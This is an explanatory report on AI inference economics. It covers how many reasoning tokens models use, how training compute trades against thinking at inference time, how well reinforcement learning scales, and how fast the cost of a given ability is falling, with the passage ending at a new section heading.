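In the standard harness, maximum reasoning effort cost about half as much as none and scored far higher. This is probably because a model that plans each move properly needs fewer moves, so it rereads the history fewer times. The choice of harness mattered even more than the effort level. On the games that the model solved with both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer total tokens when it kept its earlier reasoning, presumably because it didn't have to work the same things out again.

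### Where extra tokens bought little

Wani and colleagues, who work for the computer maker Lenovo, looked for the kinds of task on which reasoning earns its cost. They assembled 151 runs covering 27 model configurations and seven benchmarks, mostly from data published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and compared reasoning models with non-reasoning baselines. Their measure is

score = accuracy gain in percentage points / (tokens with reasoning / tokens without)

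A gain of five points for five times the tokens scores 1, which the paper treats as breaking even. On average, reasoning scored above 1 on AIME 2025, on the programming test LiveCodeBench and on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. It did poorly on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and was weak on GPQA Diamond. The paper attributes this to the fact that steps in a mathematical argument or a program depend on earlier steps, so working through them helps, but thinking longer can't supply a fact the model never learned. On some tests, the baseline score was also already high, which left little room for improvement.

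The break-even point is arbitrary, as Wani and colleagues acknowledge, because one more correct answer in a hundred is worth far more in some jobs than in others. The comparisons between effort levels are easier to interpret. Their data imply these changes in the number of tokens:

| Model and test | Change in effort | Tokens multiplied by | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, AIME 2025 | Medium to xhigh | 2.3 | +2.3 |
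| GPT-5.2, MMLU-Pro | Medium to xhigh | 5.9 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2, LiveCodeBench | Medium to xhigh | 3.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.5, GPQA Diamond | High to xhigh | 1.7 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond | High to max | 2.7 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | High to max | 1.6 | +2.4 |

Wani and colleagues suggest that the two declines are cases of overthinking, in which extra reasoning leads a model away from a good answer. They may be right, but GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the 1.7-point decline is about three questions. The table is better evidence that the extra tokens didn't clearly help on those tests than that they did harm.

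Across all the reasoning runs, reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7 per cent of the total cost, and more than 99 per cent in several runs of leading models. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, the share rose from 76.7 per cent at high effort to 85.5 per cent at xhigh.

They also estimated what the same tokens would cost on an eight-chip server that the customer owns. Spread over five years, a cost of $1.013 million comes to 38 cents a minute. At that rate, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, costs 14 cents per million tokens, compared with $3.60 from a cloud provider. Across the six models they tested, owning the server cut the cost by a factor of 2 to nearly 26. Lenovo sells such servers. The estimate assumes that the owner can keep the server busy, so a company with occasional bursts of work would pay much more per token.

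Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, asked a different question: how much do models of similar accuracy differ in the tokens they use? They chose 200 problems in mathematics, programming and science that between 10 and 90 per cent of a sample of models' attempts got right, preferring those on which token counts varied most. That choice makes the differences stand out, so they are probably larger than a typical user would see. The current version covers 37 models and settings, including these:

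| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Average tokens per problem | Output cost for all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 90.0% | 13,271 | $79.60 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 86.0% | 4,692 | $28.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 28,582 | $142.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 | $37.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (max) | 82.5% | 83,585 | $4.70 |
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 82.0% | 3,177 | $9.50 |

GPT-5.5's xhigh setting solved eight more problems than medium for an extra $51.40, or $6.43 each. At medium effort, the average correct answer cost 16 cents. An average cost per answer doesn't show how much the last few cost, though someone who needs those eight answers may still find them cheap.

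A model can also use more tokens than another and still cost less. DeepSeek V4 Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 to reach almost the same accuracy, but its whole run cost half as much because its price per token was so low. But Du and colleagues also found that the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $12.60 at max effort and was slightly less accurate than GPT-5.4. A small model can lose much of the advantage of its low price by using many more tokens. In their results for Qwen3.5, a family of open models, the smallest model averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5 per cent right, while the largest averaged 26,200 and got 67.5 per cent right.

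Some of the wasted tokens go to problems that the model never solves. In OckBench, OpenAI's models generally used more tokens on harder problems, and their token use often stayed high on problems that almost no model got right. The customer pays for failed attempts too, so if an attempt costs $1.53 and succeeds one time in four, each success costs $6.12 on average, even when checking the answers is free.

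### Are answers getting longer?

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the outputs of reasoning models were getting about five times longer each year (cited in Du and colleagues). At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would grow to 25,000 tokens in two years, and the price per token would have to fall by 80 per cent a year to keep the cost of an answer the same.

More recent models don't all fit that trend. Claude Opus 4.7 used about a quarter as many tokens on OckBench as Opus 4.6 and scored 1.5 points lower, while GPT-5.5 at medium effort used about 50% more than GPT-5.4 and scored four points higher. Shorter answers also may not make jobs cheaper if developers give their models longer tasks. An agent that added 1,000 tokens at each step instead of 2,000, but took 200 steps instead of 100, would read 19.9 million tokens, about twice as many.

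## Can training replace long thinking?

Training can replace some long thinking. A developer can often reach the same accuracy with a better-trained model that thinks briefly as with a less-trained one that thinks longer. The developer pays for the extra training once and for the extra thinking at every use, so the cheaper choice depends on how much people will use the model.

### Smaller models trained for longer

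By the rules of thumb for counting operations, a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens and processes T tokens for its users needs

lifetime compute = 6ND + 2NT

Training and serving users take equal compute when T = 3D, and beyond that point serving takes more. A smaller model reduces both, but the developer has to train it on more data to match the larger model's quality.

A formula from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, the Chinchilla scaling law, estimates how much more:

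loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other constants come from fitting the formula to more than 400 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula to find the lowest loss for a given training budget, without considering what the model would later cost to run.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, instead looked for the N and D that reach a given loss with the least lifetime compute. In one example, a developer plans a model with 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens for users. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on more data would be just as good and save 17 per cent of the compute. Their figures imply roughly this breakdown:

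| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.6 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Training compute (10²² operations) | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Serving compute (10²² operations) | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Total (10²² operations) | 10.0 | 8.3 |

Training the smaller model takes only about 15 per cent more compute, although it needs twice the data. A model slightly smaller than the size that minimises training compute takes almost the same compute to train, while its serving compute falls in direct proportion to its size. A somewhat smaller model therefore uses less compute overall if any use is expected, and the best size is much smaller if use will be heavy. For a model as good as a 30-billion-parameter one that will process 10 trillion tokens, Sardana and colleagues recommend 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the data, which saves 28 per cent of total compute.

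Extra training data can make up for a smaller model only to a point. As the parameter count N shrinks, the term A/N^α takes up more of the target loss, and the data needed to compensate grows ever faster. With the Chinchilla constants, a model less than about a tenth of the training-optimal size could never reach the same loss, however much data it was trained on. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 small models and found that they kept improving with more data, in one case up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. But the later tokens helped less than a formula fitted to shorter runs predicted.

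Operation counts also understate how much money a smaller model saves, because of the memory bottleneck in decoding. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips use 50 per cent of their arithmetic capacity in training and 1 per cent in generating output. For a 70-billion-parameter model that processes 2 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla recipe takes only 1.3 per cent more operations than the alternative that takes the fewest, but under these assumptions it costs 36 per cent more than the cheapest alternative. The cost difference would be smaller for an operator that fills large batches.

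### Exchange rates between training and thinking

Developers can also change how many tokens or attempts a model uses. In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Villalobos and Atkinson examined five techniques, including repeated sampling, chains of thought and search in a board game. They estimated how much extra inference would make up for less training:

| Kind of task | Compute per use multiplied by | Training compute divided by |
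|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 | about 10 |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | 100 to 1,000 | about 100 |
| Tasks with cheaply checked answers and cheap failures | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

In the other direction, they expected that 10 to 100 times more training could cut compute per use at least tenfold. They predicted that companies would make their widely used models cheap to run and keep heavy inference for internal work or a few customers.

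These estimates predate reasoning models, but at least one later comparison is roughly consistent with them. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compares models on GPQA Diamond. To score 70 per cent, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million instead of 111,300). The difference in inference compute would be smaller if the less-trained model also had fewer parameters.

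Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, tested the trade on competition mathematics. They let a version of Google's PaLM 2 either revise its answers repeatedly or search among possible solutions while another model scored the steps. Its competitor was a model about 14 times as large that answered once. For a fair comparison, both had to use the same lifetime compute. If the larger model has M times as many parameters and the same training data, the smaller one can multiply its inference compute by k, where

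6ND + k × 2NT = M × (6ND + 2NT)

k = M + 3 × (D/T) × (M − 1)

Suppose two models are trained on the same number of tokens, and the larger has 14 times as many parameters. If the larger model will generate only 0.16 times as many tokens in use as it was trained on, the smaller model can generate about 258 times as many tokens per answer for the same total compute. The multiple is this high because the larger model's extra training compute would be spread over few answers. If the larger model will generate 22 times as many tokens as it was trained on, the multiple falls to about 16.

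Extra thinking generally worked better than a larger model on easy and medium questions, or when the model would be used little, while the larger model generally worked better on hard questions and under heavy use. On the hardest questions, extra thinking helped very little, probably because more attempts don't help a model that almost never finds the right approach. Snell and colleagues chose how the model would think about each question based on its difficulty, but they didn't count the compute needed to judge that difficulty.

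The earlier studies also took the trained models as given. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked how a developer should train a model that will make many attempts at each problem. They chose the model's size, the amount of training data and the number of attempts together, under fixed budgets for training and inference. With the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one attempt, a 7-billion-parameter model can make 10 attempts and a 1-billion-parameter model can make 70. Based on 106 trained models, Roberts and colleagues predicted that the best model would be far smaller, and trained on far more data, than the Chinchilla law recommends. The models they trained to test this prediction outperformed Chinchilla-style ones.

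In that study, long training and heavy inference worked best together. Training made the small models good enough for repeated attempts to be worthwhile, and each attempt took little compute. However, all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. Roberts and colleagues studied repeated attempts, so their results may not apply to long chains of thought.

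### What reinforcement learning contributes

Reinforcement learning could make long thinking less necessary by improving each step, or more worthwhile by teaching the model to use a long chain of thought well. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that it has mostly done the second.

Ord's evidence comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord assumes was its starting point. Ord plotted the reasoning model's accuracy against the number of tokens it used and fitted a trend line. At the number of tokens the older model used, the gap between its accuracy and the line is the gain from reinforcement learning without longer answers. The rest of the gain comes from longer chains of thought.

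| Test | Gain at the same length (points) | Further gain from longer chains (points) | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice exam problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the first 6 points of improvement added no cost per use, while the other 28 required longer chains, so customers paid for up to 30 times as many tokens as in the older model's answers. Both gains depended on reinforcement learning, which taught the model to use the longer chains, so the older model would not necessarily have gained 28 points just by writing more.

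### The 10,000-fold estimate

Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning a developer would need to match a given increase in thinking. OpenAI's announcement of o1 paired its chart of AIME accuracy against inference compute with one against reinforcement learning compute, also on a logarithmic axis. Ord read the two charts as follows:

- 100 times more inference raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent.
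- 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent.

The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. In general, if a tenfold increase adds b_inf points for inference and b_RL points for reinforcement learning,

increase in reinforcement learning = (increase in inference)^(b_inf / b_RL)

When the ratio of the slopes is 2, the developer has to increase reinforcement learning by the square of the increase in inference it is meant to match. Matching 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, and matching 3 times more inference takes about 10 times more.

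The estimate is very sensitive to the slopes because their ratio is an exponent. Taken literally, a rise from 33 to 66 per cent is a slope of 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, and at that slope a gain of 60 points would take about 4,300 times more compute. A slope of 20 points would lower that to 1,000 times, and a slope of 12 points would raise it to 100,000 times.

Ord also looked at a chart from OpenAI's launch of o3, which shows accuracy on a version of AIME rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, close to the same slope. OpenAI used about 10 times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same scores. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3. The GPT-5 comparison is weak evidence, because Ord did not know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had used for it and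 only noted that a further tenfold increase would fit the pattern.

In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agreed that, for tasks a model can already solve, more inference is often more efficient than more reinforcement learning. But it objected that Ord had read the slopes from a few data points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. Ord's November 2025 paper partly addresses this objection, since it includes a version of the o1 charts that has relative numbers and confirms the hundredfold range. Those charts still have few points, all from one company and one kind of test.

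Epoch AI's stronger objection is that better algorithms can make the reinforcement learning curve steeper. In an experiment it cited, a newer training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used method. If b_RL doubled and b_inf stayed the same, the exponent would fall from 2 to 1, and 100 times more reinforcement learning would match 100 times more inference. The experiment shows that the slope can change, but it used much less compute than o1 or o3, so the slope it found may not hold for the largest models.

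### Evidence from newer experiments

The experiment that Epoch AI cited comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time comparing training recipes and fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ the starting accuracy, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B the steepness. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a 100,000-hour run using their best recipe, and the rest of the run followed the prediction. Some changes to the recipe mostly affected the steepness, while others raised the ceiling. For example, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent.

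These results support Epoch AI's view that the slope depends on the method. But they suggest that returns can become worse than Ord estimated, because an S-curve flattens near its ceiling. If B is 1, a developer who has reached half of the possible gain needs 10 times the compute to reach 91 per cent of it. The next tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points.

The gain from reinforcement learning also seems to depend on pre-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Over the range they studied, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added about the same number of points. The gain was larger for models pre-trained on more data, and the number of parameters mattered less. They found a similar pattern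 in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. If this holds for larger models, small models pre-trained on a lot of data would be cheap to run and also respond well to reinforcement learning.

Shen and colleagues estimated that the best share of training compute to use for reinforcement learning rises with the compute budget, from about 20 per cent for a 50-million-parameter chess model to 28 per cent for a 680-million-parameter one. This estimate doesn't measure how much thinking time a given amount of reinforcement learning could replace.

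Larger developers also don't publish enough to settle the question. Microsoft AI (2026) says it designed the reinforcement learning system for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to produce steady gains on a logarithmic scale over many thousands of steps. Ord and Epoch AI could both accept that, since they disagree about how steep such gains are.

Reinforcement learning can also replace repeated attempts. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 4 to 10 per cent, the number of attempts needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success falls from 74 to 29. But the model may become worse at other problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on mathematics problems and tested them with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, the trained model did better than the original with one attempt but solved fewer problems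 with 1,024.

They think this happens because training makes the model favour some strategies over others. Across 16 answers per question, one model used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies before training and 2.66 after. There were exceptions, particularly on tasks the original model rarely solved. On a planning task called BoxNet, training raised that model's success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024 attempts. A customer who would have bought a thousand attempts may therefore gain or lose from the extra training, depending on the task.

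### When more reinforcement learning is worth it

Even at Ord's exchange rate, more reinforcement learning can be a bargain for a widely used model. Let r be the compute a developer has already spent on reinforcement learning, as a fraction of pre-training compute. Ten times as much adds 9r × 6ND operations. The alternative, tripling the number of tokens per use, adds 2 × 2NT. More reinforcement learning therefore takes less compute if

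T > 13.5 × r × D

where T is the number of tokens the model would serve without the extra thinking. The table applies this to a model trained on 33 trillion tokens, like DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

| Reinforcement learning so far, relative to pre-training | Extra training compute for 10 times more | Tokens served at which it pays off |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 0.34 × pre-training | 17 trillion |
| 100% | 9 × pre-training | 446 trillion |
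| 1,000% | 90 × pre-training | 4,455 trillion |

Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. At that level, more reinforcement learning pays off even if the model serves only about half as many tokens as it trained on. According to an xAI chart that Ord cites, by July 2025 the company was using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold from there would multiply the total training bill by 5.5. If Epoch AI is right that better methods can double the slope, the condition becomes T > 3 × r × D, and the threshold in the middle row falls from 446 trillion tokens to 99 trillion.

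Ord's larger concern is that developers will become unable to afford further increases in compute. Each numbered GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Ord estimates that a similar improvement would take 1,000 times as much compute for inference or 1,000,000 times as much for reinforcement learning. In November 2025, Ord expected another jump or two in reasoning ability before reinforcement learning became too expensive to scale much further. Models have improved a great deal since then, but outsiders don't know how much compute developers used for reinforcement learning, so they can't tell whether the amount needed for a given improvement has changed. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord wrote in February 2026 that gains from scaling inference would also soon start to run out.

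Developers can also train a model specifically to think less. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Meta penalised its Muse Spark model during reinforcement learning for using too many reasoning tokens, a method Meta calls "thought compression". The drop in token use between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on OckBench shows how large such savings can be, whatever method Anthropic used. Savings are probably easiest to find where a model repeats itself or checks an answer more often than it needs to. Some outputs are long because the task is large, as *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* (2026) argues. A model writing a large program will need many tokens however well its developer has trained it.

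## How fast does the cost of a given ability fall?

The cost of reaching a fixed score on a test has fallen by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 a year, according to the broadest recent estimates. Over much the same period, the best available model has become more expensive to run, and the list prices of individual models have barely moved. "The price of AI" can refer to any of these three measures:

- Price per token is what a provider charges for a token from a particular model.
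- The cost of a given ability is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a stated level of performance.
- The cost of the best model is what a customer pays to have the strongest model of the day do a task.

The price per token and the number of tokens needed can move in opposite directions, as in a case Epoch AI described in February 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort used about 5 million tokens to reach the same score. Each token cost a little over three times as much, but the total cost still fell by a factor of about 3 in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about 5 per year (3^(12/8)).

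### Reaching the same score for less

From cases like this, Epoch AI estimated "very roughly" that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Its fuller analysis in September, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), used five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill to track the lowest cost of reaching a given score since 2023. That cost fell by an average of 47 per cent per quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

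In the best-known example from that analysis, the price fell much faster than average. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for about $0.30 a question. (They call the model o3, but give o3-mini's release date.) By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the fall at 725-fold in under 18 months, which is at least 80-fold a year.

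Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a somewhat slower trend. They took token prices from archived web pages dating from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on a test. They then fitted

log(cost of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 100 per cent. For models with the same score, the cost falls each year by a factor of e^(−β₂). The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, since a careful customer would choose one of those.

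| Test | Data points | Cost divided by, per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 42 | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 13 | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software result is uncertain enough to be consistent with no fall. With every model included, the three factors drop to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

The rate also depends heavily on the score one chooses. Among models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, the cost fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band. The first model to reach a high score is often expensive, so later models can undercut it by a wide margin. This may be why *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* (2025) reports a much faster rate. Its main data come from 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, and each cost curve starts when a model first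 reached a given score. Halving every two months is a 64-fold fall each year, though other ways of fitting the line give falls from 33-fold to nearly 150-fold.

### Why token prices fall more slowly

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, measured token prices directly. Du compiled 62 price records from seven developers between 2020 and 2026, divided the models into three tiers, and fitted an exponential curve to each:

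P(t) = P₀ × e^(−λt), with a half-life of ln 2 / λ

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Half-life of the price | Fall per year | Variation the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 47% | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 36% | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 18% | 3% |

The title refers to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Prices in the two lower tiers took less than two years to halve. In the flagship tier, the curve fits too poorly to show much of a trend.

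Du attributes the flagship exception to reasoning models, which cost an average of 31.5 times as much per token as other models over four quarters. The ratio ranged from 83 times as much in late 2024 to about half as much in early 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 arrived at $0.55 per million input tokens while o1 cost $15. Du concludes that the premium came from market power, not higher costs. Competition clearly mattered, but we can't infer what o1 cost OpenAI to run from DeepSeek's price.

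There is also a simpler explanation for the slow fall. When a developer replaces its flagship with a better model at a similar price, the customer gets more for the same money, but the price per token doesn't change. Sorting models by price adds to the problem, because a model that becomes cheap enough drops out of the flagship tier. (Du doesn't apply the cut-offs consistently either. GPT-4 is listed as a flagship model, but it also starts the example of falling mid-tier prices.)

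Du's own records show a much faster fall if one follows the price of a given level of ability instead. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023. By February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and did better on most tests. That is a 300-fold fall in 23 months, or about 20-fold a year. The economy tier's half-life implies that its tokens became 47 per cent cheaper each year, which is less than a twofold fall. Roodman found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by 47 per cent each quarter.

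Statistically adjusting token prices for ability doesn't fully close the gap between estimates. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) matched 21,024 list prices to a capability scale built from 4,605 test scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the prices of models already on sale fell by about 7 per cent a year, while the price of constant capability fell by about 40 per cent a year (95 per cent interval, 10 to 59 per cent). *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) put the fall at about 70 per cent a year on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between developers' models. In both studies, the fall came from new models entering the market, so a customer who stays with an old model gets little of the saving.

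Token prices also miss any saving from shorter reasoning, which was the whole saving in the FrontierMath case. Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Roodman looked for the cheapest option. That difference can't fully explain the gap between their results, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above two capability thresholds and found falls of only 37 and 57 per cent a year. Zhu did not establish any fall in the cost per completed task, but the data are a weak test of Roodman's result because the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu applied to earlier months, and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

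### The best model costs more to run

While the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on their three tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. They use a hypothetical example to explain how both can happen. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next percentage point of performance takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one.

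Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes a cost per task, which it calculates by dividing the total cost of running its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests, by the number of tasks. These were some of the results in June 2026:

| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (unavailable to customers at the time) | 60 | $3.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 56 | $1.78 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 55 | $0.99 |
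| DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | 44 | $0.04 |

The top entry in the table scores 16 points higher than the bottom entry and costs about 80 times as much. A customer who needs only a score of 44 pays far less than one who needs the highest score.

The price of reaching the lower scores soon fell further. On 31 July, Artificial Analysis gave a new version of DeepSeek V4 Flash a score of 50, 10 points above the previous version. The price per output token hardly changed. Willison (2026) lists the new version at $0.27 per million, and the earlier version's bill on OckBench works out at about $0.28 per million.

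*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 post by the software company CatalystNeuro, estimates from the cost-per-task data that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. At that rate, work that cost $1.78 with Opus 4.8 in June 2026 would cost 6 cents a year later. If the cost fell 13-fold a year instead, the same work would cost 14 cents, and if it fell 5-fold, 36 cents.

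### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes by looking at open-weight models, which any company can download and serve. Competition should keep their prices close to cost, so a fall in price mostly reflects better technology. Dividing that fall by the fall in chip costs leaves the part due to better models and software. Their figures imply this breakdown, in which the factors multiply to give the total:

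| Source of saving | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better models and serving software | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Remainder, including lower profit margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total fall per year | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The chip figure comes from an earlier estimate that hardware of a given performance gets 30 per cent cheaper each year. That rate may be too low for inference, which depends on memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the 30 per cent estimate mostly reflects arithmetic, some of the saving in the second row is due to chips.

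At the other extreme, Du's breakdown gives chips a share of −0.9 per cent and leaves a residual of about 104 per cent, which Du credits to software and model design. But the residual contains everything the calculation left out, probably including price cuts by competing firms, which Du considers the main cause of the fall after May 2024.

The factor of about 3 for better models and software also combines several improvements. One is serving software, such as speculative decoding and cache compression, which makes each token cheaper to produce on the same chips. Another is the mixture-of-experts design, which cuts DeepSeek-V3's arithmetic per token by a factor of about 18, according to Du. The factor of 18 is not an annual rate, and Gundlach and colleagues did not measure these improvements separately.

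Distillation reduces the size of the model needed for a given ability. The developer has a large model solve many problems, keeps the good solutions along with their reasoning, and trains a smaller model to reproduce them token by token. The smaller model can learn this way even from problems it could never have solved by itself, whereas with reinforcement learning alone it would have to find a correct solution before it could learn from one. The developer pays once to generate the solutions, and the smaller model is then cheaper every time it is used. Someone has to build the expensive model first, so these savings depend on continued spending on frontier models.

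In July 2026, Inkling Small scored within a point of Inkling on the Artificial Analysis index with less than a third of the parameters. The comparison doesn't show how much of this was due to distillation.

Shorter reasoning can save even more on some tasks. GPT-5.2 used between an eighth and a ninth of o4-mini's tokens on FrontierMath, so it cost less overall despite its higher price per token. Epoch AI also notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less verbose between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

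None of these breakdowns is precise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten across sources.

### Will costs keep falling this fast?

All of these rates rely on test scores, which may overstate the ability of cheap models. Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Test questions can also leak into training data, which raises newer models' scores without making them more capable.

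Zhu found signs consistent with leaked questions in six of the nine tests that could be examined. Removing those six tests hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the spacing between them on the capability scale. A given difference in capability then went with a smaller difference in price, so the improvement in newer models counted for less in the index. In the version of the index that treats capability scores as exact, removing the tests reduced the annual fall in price from 59 to 32 per cent. In Zhu's preferred version, it reduced the fall from 40 to 29 per cent, with an interval that includes no fall. If the same problem affects the tests that Roodman used, the cost of useful work has fallen more slowly than the cost of a test score.

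Epoch AI thinks there is probably a size below which a model can't be a strong general agent, however well its developer distils it. The cost of reaching the lowest band of GPQA Diamond scores has fallen slowly, by 1.7-fold a year, which fits this idea. Once a very small model can reach a score, most of the remaining savings have to come from cheaper chips, and chips alone would provide a fall almost that fast. The limit doesn't seem close yet for more demanding work. In August 2026, Willison called Qwen 3.8 27B "truly astonishing" when comparing its 27 billion parameters with the 753 billion and 1.7 trillion of other models.

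Prices can also stop falling for economic reasons, such as a chip shortage. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, but seven flat months don't show that the trend has ended. The index had moved in jumps before, with half of its total change coming in two months when several cheap models entered the market.

### Why spending can rise as costs fall

Total spending is the cost of a use multiplied by the number of uses. If customers respond to a lower price p by buying Q = k × p^(−ε) uses, where k is a constant, then

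total spending = p × Q = k × p^(1−ε)

The exponent ε is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. Suppose the price falls tenfold. If ε is 0.5, use rises by a factor of 3.2 and spending falls by 68 per cent. If ε is 1.5, use rises by a factor of 32 and spending more than triples. Economists call the second case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal.

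Use of AI on OpenRouter has grown faster than its price has fallen. According to Zhang and colleagues, weekly use there rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, nearly 14,000-fold. A price fall of 70 per cent a year would have made a given ability about 25 times cheaper over the same 32 months. These figures don't give a value for ε, because the marketplace also gained new customers and the models became far more capable. Agents that reread their own work also use many more tokens per job than a chatbot does.

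Customers also spend their savings on better models. Last year's abilities get cheaper, but on the trend that Gundlach and colleagues found, the cost per task at least triples each year for someone who always buys the best model. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of programming tokens on OpenRouter halves about every nine weeks as customers switch to newer models. The share doesn't decline in translation, presumably because older models already translate well enough.

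## What do AI companies earn and spend on running models?

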